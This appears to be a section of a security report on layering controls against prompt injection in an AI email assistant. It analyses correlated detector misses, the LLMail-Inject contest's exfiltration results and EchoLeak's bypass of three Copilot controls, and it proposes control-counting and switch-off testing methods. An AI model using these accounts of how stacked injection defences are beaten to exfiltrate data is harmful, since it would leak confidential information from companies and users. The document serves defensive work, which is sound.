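Controls share misses because some attacks are harder to catch than others. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for this. Let θ_A(x) and θ_B(x) be the probabilities that detectors A and B miss a particular attack x, and let Q_A and Q_B be their average miss rates. If the two detectors fail independently on any given attack, then

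P(both miss) = Q_A Q_B + cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance is positive if the attacks that A tends to miss are also hard for B, and negative if B is good at catching them. In a made-up example, attacks are either open instructions to the assistant or plausible business requests, and every detector misses 10% of attacks when the two types are equally common.

| Pair of detectors | Both miss, equal mix | Both miss, plausible requests only |
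|---|---|---|
| Alike: each misses 2% of open instructions and 18% of plausible requests | 1.64% | 3.24% |
| Unlike: one is as above, and the other misses 18% of open instructions and 2% of plausible requests | 0.36% | 0.36% |

An attacker who notices that plausible requests work better will stop sending open instructions. That switch doubles the failure rate of the similar pair but does not raise that of the unlike pair. A buyer should therefore ask for a detector's results on each type of attack, because an average can hide poor results on the type that attackers will choose.

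### A contest to get past stacked defences

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest that tested how defences work together on a simulated email assistant. The 839 participants made 461,640 prompt injection attempts, using 208,095 distinct attacks. They knew how each defence worked, faced no penalty for failure and received feedback after every attempt, whereas real attackers seldom learn so much from a failed email.

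The contest's exfiltration level was similar to the finance assistant's situation. A simulated user asked about the second-quarter budget, and software retrieved the ten most relevant emails. The attacker's email had to be among those ten and get the assistant to send a profit forecast from another email to an outside address. The organisers tested four defences, first separately and then together. The table shows the share of teams that beat each one when the assistant ran on GPT-4o mini.

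| Defence | How it works | Teams that beat it |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | Judges the wording of incoming text | 60.0% |
| Spotlighting | Marks outside text as data and tells the model not to follow it | 52.9% |
| TaskTracker | Checks the model's internal activity for signs that outside text has changed its task | 44.0% |
| LLM judge | Asks a language model to flag injections | 31.8% |
| All four | An attack must get past every defence | 16.6% |

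If the four defences had failed independently, only 4.4% of teams would have beaten them all (0.600 × 0.529 × 0.440 × 0.318). The actual share was almost four times as high. Stacking was still worthwhile because it roughly halved the attackers' success rate compared with the best single defence.

The comparison with 4.4% is only suggestive, because the teams differed in skill. Suppose half the teams beat any defence 90% of the time and the other half 10%. Each of two defences would lose to 50% of teams. Multiplying those rates would give 25% of teams beating both, but the true figure would be 41%, even if the defences failed independently for each team. The teams that attempted the full stack may also have been more determined. On the other hand, a team could use a different email against each single defence, but needed one email that beat all four.

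A later test avoids the problem of differing teams because Abdelnabi and colleagues ran several detectors on the same 25,323 attacks from the contest's first phase. All of these attacks had got the assistant to call its email tool. The detectors included two versions of TaskTracker, which read the activity of two related Microsoft models, Phi-3 and Phi-4. Each predicted rate below is the product of the individual detectors' miss rates.

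| Detectors used together | Misses if independent | Actual misses |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier and TaskTracker on Phi-3 | 9.5% | 11.0% |
| Text classifier and TaskTracker on Phi-4 | 4.7% | 7.6% |
| Both versions of TaskTracker | 2.8% | 7.3% |
| Text classifier and both versions of TaskTracker | 1.1% | 4.4% |
| All of these and the LLM judge | Under 0.01% | 0.2% |

Every combination missed more attacks than it would have if the detectors failed independently, and among the pairs the gap was widest for the two versions of TaskTracker. On its own, the Phi-4 version missed 11.9% of attacks. Adding the Phi-3 version, which missed 23.9% alone, cut that to 7.3%. Adding the text classifier instead, which missed 39.6% alone, cut it to 7.6%. A much weaker detector of a different kind therefore helped almost as much as a second version of TaskTracker.

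The LLM judge did best, missing 0.6% of these attacks on its own, though its miss rate rose to 3.5% on attacks from the second phase, after participants had had more time to adapt. Teams that eventually beat the judge at the exfiltration level failed an average of 535 times before their first success, compared with 55 for the text classifier.

For that phase, in spring 2025, the organisers strengthened all the defences, added filters and blocked paraphrases of earlier attacks. Nobody beat the full stack on GPT-4o mini, but three teams beat it on the weaker Phi-3 model, and the organisers had left out the exfiltration level. Because they changed so much at once, we can't tell from the result which improvement mattered most.

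The contest also suggests that a detector and the model's resistance can complement each other. In the first phase, the assistant called the email tool in about 19% of the attempts that the detectors flagged, but in only 4% of those they missed. An email bland enough to pass a detector may be less effective at steering the model. But some participants sent harmless emails to probe the defences, which would also lower the 4% figure.

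The attacks also worked on models that were not in the contest. They succeeded 58% of the time on GPT-4o, 22.8% on GPT-5, and 32% on Meta's version of SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection. On earlier benchmarks, attacks on that model had succeeded less than 5% of the time. When the researchers had a model write 500 new attacks based on the successful ones, 10 worked on GPT-5.2. All these models are older than the best ones companies can buy in late 2026.

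None of the contest's defences limited where the assistant could send mail. Such a limit would have stopped the attacks in the exfiltration level, because the company had no reason to permit the attacker's address. The 16.6% therefore reflects what a determined attacker can do against a stack of defences that all depend on recognising or resisting the attacker's text. It is little guide to how a stack that includes a software limit would perform.

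### Four questions to test independence

A company can check any two controls by asking four questions:

1. Do both read text that the attacker wrote or dictated?
2. Do both use the same model, or closely related models?
3. Does the same vendor supply both?
4. Can one administrator, or someone with that person's login, change both?

If the answer to any question is yes, one weakness may defeat both controls, and the company should count them as one control against that weakness. The table applies the questions to some of the finance assistant's possible controls.

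| Pair of controls | What they share | How to count them |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction in the prompt and training against injection | Text, model and usually vendor | One |
| Two detectors that scan incoming mail | Text, and perhaps model or vendor | One |
| A detector and the director's approval | Text, since a plausible lie can fool both | One against lies, two against hidden instructions |
| Recipient lists on the tool server and the mail server | Often the same list and administrator | One against a bad entry, two against a faulty tool |
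| A recipient list and a rule on who may read each file | Perhaps an administrator | Two, if different people manage them |

Two controls can still fail together even if the answer to all four questions is no. For example, both might look up addresses in the same supplier database, so one false entry would defeat both. After the four questions, someone should therefore try to name a single event that would get past both controls.

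EchoLeak bypassed three of Copilot's controls, all from the same vendor. The injection classifier checked an email the attacker wrote, and the link filter checked an answer the attacker could influence. The browser's allow-list did not interpret text, but it permitted a service that forwarded requests.

Simply counting these three controls would have overstated the protection, even though their flaws were different, because the gaps in the filter and the allow-list existed before the attack and were open every time. Once the researchers had found those gaps, only the classifier could still stop them. In double contingency terms, two of the three failures had already occurred unnoticed.

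### One limit, two, or more

The argument for a single enforced limit is that it can prevent exfiltration completely. Willison's three conditions imply that removing any one prevents the theft, and Rahman and Kim's allow-list scored zero by definition. If the assistant has no way to send anything, a second control has nothing left to stop. A company may also maintain one simple limit better than five complicated ones.

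Limits are often less complete than their designers believe, which weakens this position. Salesforce's allow-list contained an expired domain, and the one in Claude Cowork permitted uploads to an attacker's account. One limit is therefore enough if it removes a capability altogether and the company has tested that, or if a leak would do little harm. An allow-list of 200 suppliers does not remove the capability to send data to an attacker, because the attacker needs to control only one supplier's account.

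Requiring two independent controls protects the company if one of them has a flaw that nobody has found yet. Two is the fewest that can keep a single mistake from causing a leak, though it may still be too few. The controls have to address different weaknesses. For example, one could restrict who may read a file and the other who may receive mail.

Chemical engineers decide how many independent safeguards to use according to the possible harm. They choose an acceptable accident rate and add safeguards until their estimate falls below it. A company can likewise rank its data by the harm a leak would do and require more controls for the most harmful. A finance director's files, for example, range from payment dates to unpublished results. But the company can't calculate the number of controls as the engineers do, because nobody knows how often a capable attacker will target it or how often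 each control would fail. Even for fuel tanks, Chambers and colleagues found that most of the analyses they reviewed used some data that were inappropriate or highly uncertain, and only one tested how much its conclusion depended on an assumption.

Engineers also disagree about partly dependent controls, which a layers of protection analysis usually does not count. *Dependent, independent, and pseudo‐independent protection layers in risk analysis (2015)* argues that this is too pessimistic, but that treating such layers as fully independent is too optimistic. For an email agent, the company should not count partly dependent controls, such as its detectors and instructions, towards the required number, because attackers look for whatever the controls have in common. It should still keep them, since they prevent many leaks.

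### What extra layers cost

Adding detectors raises more false alarms. Abdelnabi and colleagues tested theirs on 1,000 ordinary emails from the public Enron archive. The text classifier flagged none of them, the LLM judge 5.0%, and the two versions of TaskTracker 4.0% and 5.7%. Together they flagged 10%. At that rate, a director who receives 100 emails a day would have about ten wrongly blocked or held. The researchers consider this unacceptable in practice without further adjustment.

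A defence can also appear to work because it stops the assistant from working properly. When the contest's organisers applied spotlighting to Phi-3 with ten emails in the context, almost no attacks succeeded. They suspect the model could not process the altered formatting. Security tests should therefore also measure how much ordinary work the assistant still completes.

Extra controls can create new risks. A detector on a vendor's server receives a copy of every email it checks, so the data could also leak from the vendor. Administrators have to update each control and deal with its refusals, and busy ones may loosen its rules to reduce that work. An approver may read a message less carefully if they know a scanner will check it afterwards.

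The company should add a control only if it can name a specific failure that the new control would catch and the existing ones would miss. A second injection detector from the same vendor probably wouldn't meet this standard, but a mail-server check on recipients would, because it catches a malicious mail tool that no injection detector can detect.

### An answer for the finance assistant

The table sets a minimum for three classes of data. It counts only limits that software enforces outside the model.

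| Data | Controls that must fail | Suitable controls |
|---|---|---|
| Routine, such as a supplier's own payment dates | One | A recipient list on the mail server |
| Confidential, such as contracts and staff records | Two | The recipient list, and a rule on who may read each file |
| Most damaging, such as the unpublished forecast | Three | Both of these, and no access to the file in any session that reads outside mail |

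Three controls are appropriate for the forecast because an attacker may already have bypassed one, and another may have an undiscovered flaw. The reactor rule similarly requires enough redundancy to remain while one component is out of service.

Leaking login codes or password-reset links could do as much damage as leaking the forecast, but the assistant does not need to read them. The mail server can move these messages to a folder that the assistant's login cannot open. This is simpler than guarding them with three controls after the assistant has seen them.

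For the forecast, the company could run two sessions with different logins. The everyday session reads outside mail and can write to colleagues and known suppliers, but it cannot open the forecast. The forecast session can open the file but receives no outside text, and the mail server lets it write only to the director, the chief executive and the auditor. In both sessions, the tool server also applies the reader rule, which stops any message that draws on the forecast from going to anyone else.

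The next table shows how many of these controls still stand after a single bad event.

| Event | Access limit | Reader rule | Recipient list | Controls left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger's email injects the everyday session | Holds | Holds | Holds | 3 |
| An attacker takes over a supplier's account | Holds | Holds | Beaten | 2 |
| A malicious mail tool adds a hidden recipient to the forecast session's email | Does not apply | Beaten | Holds | 1 |
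| A colleague copies the figures into an unlabelled shared file | Beaten | Beaten | Holds against strangers | 1 |
| An intruder steals a login that administers all three | Beaten | Beaten | Beaten | 0 |

A company that only counted its controls would report three in every row. The last row shows why different people should administer the mail server and the file permissions. One stolen login would then leave at least one control working.

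The unlabelled copy is a more ordinary problem, and it defeats two controls because the access limit and the reader rule both depend on the file's permissions and label. If an attacker also controls a supplier's account, the forecast can leak. Content inspection that looks for the forecast's actual figures would help because it does not need a label, although a prompt-injected agent could disguise the numbers. The company could instead require approval for any outside message that draws on an internal file.

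### Testing with controls switched off

A test with every control switched on cannot show how many of them work. If nothing leaks, one control may have done all the work while the others were useless. The company should therefore switch the controls off in turn, using a copy of the assistant and invented data:

1. Set up a test mailbox, a dummy forecast with figures that appear nowhere else, and an outside account that the company controls.
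2. Switch off all the controls and check that the dummy forecast reaches the outside account. If it does not, the test cannot detect a leak.
3. Switch all the controls on, then switch off one at a time. If the forecast leaks at any point, only the control that is now off had been preventing it.
4. For data that needs three controls, also switch off each pair, so that each control has to stop the leak alone.
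5. Switch everything back on, and have a second person confirm it.

During each run, staff should watch every channel in the inventory. They should also repeat the test for each event in the table above, because a recipient list that blocks a stranger's address will still allow a supplier's hijacked account.

A model that refuses every malicious request can hide weaknesses in the other controls, because it never calls the mail tool and so the recipient list is never tested. Testers should therefore also replace the model with a short script that makes the forbidden tool calls directly. This shows what would happen if an attacker fully controlled the model.

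Software limits need varied tests more than repeated ones. A recipient list that blocks an address once will normally block it every time, so testers should try different recipient fields, address formats and file types. A model or detector can behave differently each time, so it needs many trials. Even then, zero leaks only sets an upper limit on the failure rate.

If the true leak rate is p, the chance of seeing no leaks in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper confidence limit of about 3/n.

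| Trials without a leak | Upper limit on the leak rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Rahman and Kim's limit of 7.4% for 48 trials is slightly higher than 3/48, or 6.25%, because they used a stricter method. Either way, a company that wants evidence that its leak rate is below one in 1,000 needs about 3,000 trials without a leak.

An organization cannot save effort by testing two controls separately and multiplying their miss rates. If each control lets nothing through in 300 trials, it probably misses less than 1% of attacks like those tested. Multiplying gives a miss rate below 0.01% for the pair, but that figure is valid only if the controls fail independently, which separate tests do not show. Confirming it by testing the pair together would take about 30,000 trials, so in practice the argument for independence has to come from how the controls work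 and who runs them.

The limit of 3/n also applies only to attacks like those in the test. Three hundred rewordings of one email are closer to one trial than to 300, and an attacker can send something the testers never thought of. The company should therefore test several kinds of attack, add new ones as researchers publish them, and repeat the tests whenever it changes the model, a tool or a permission.
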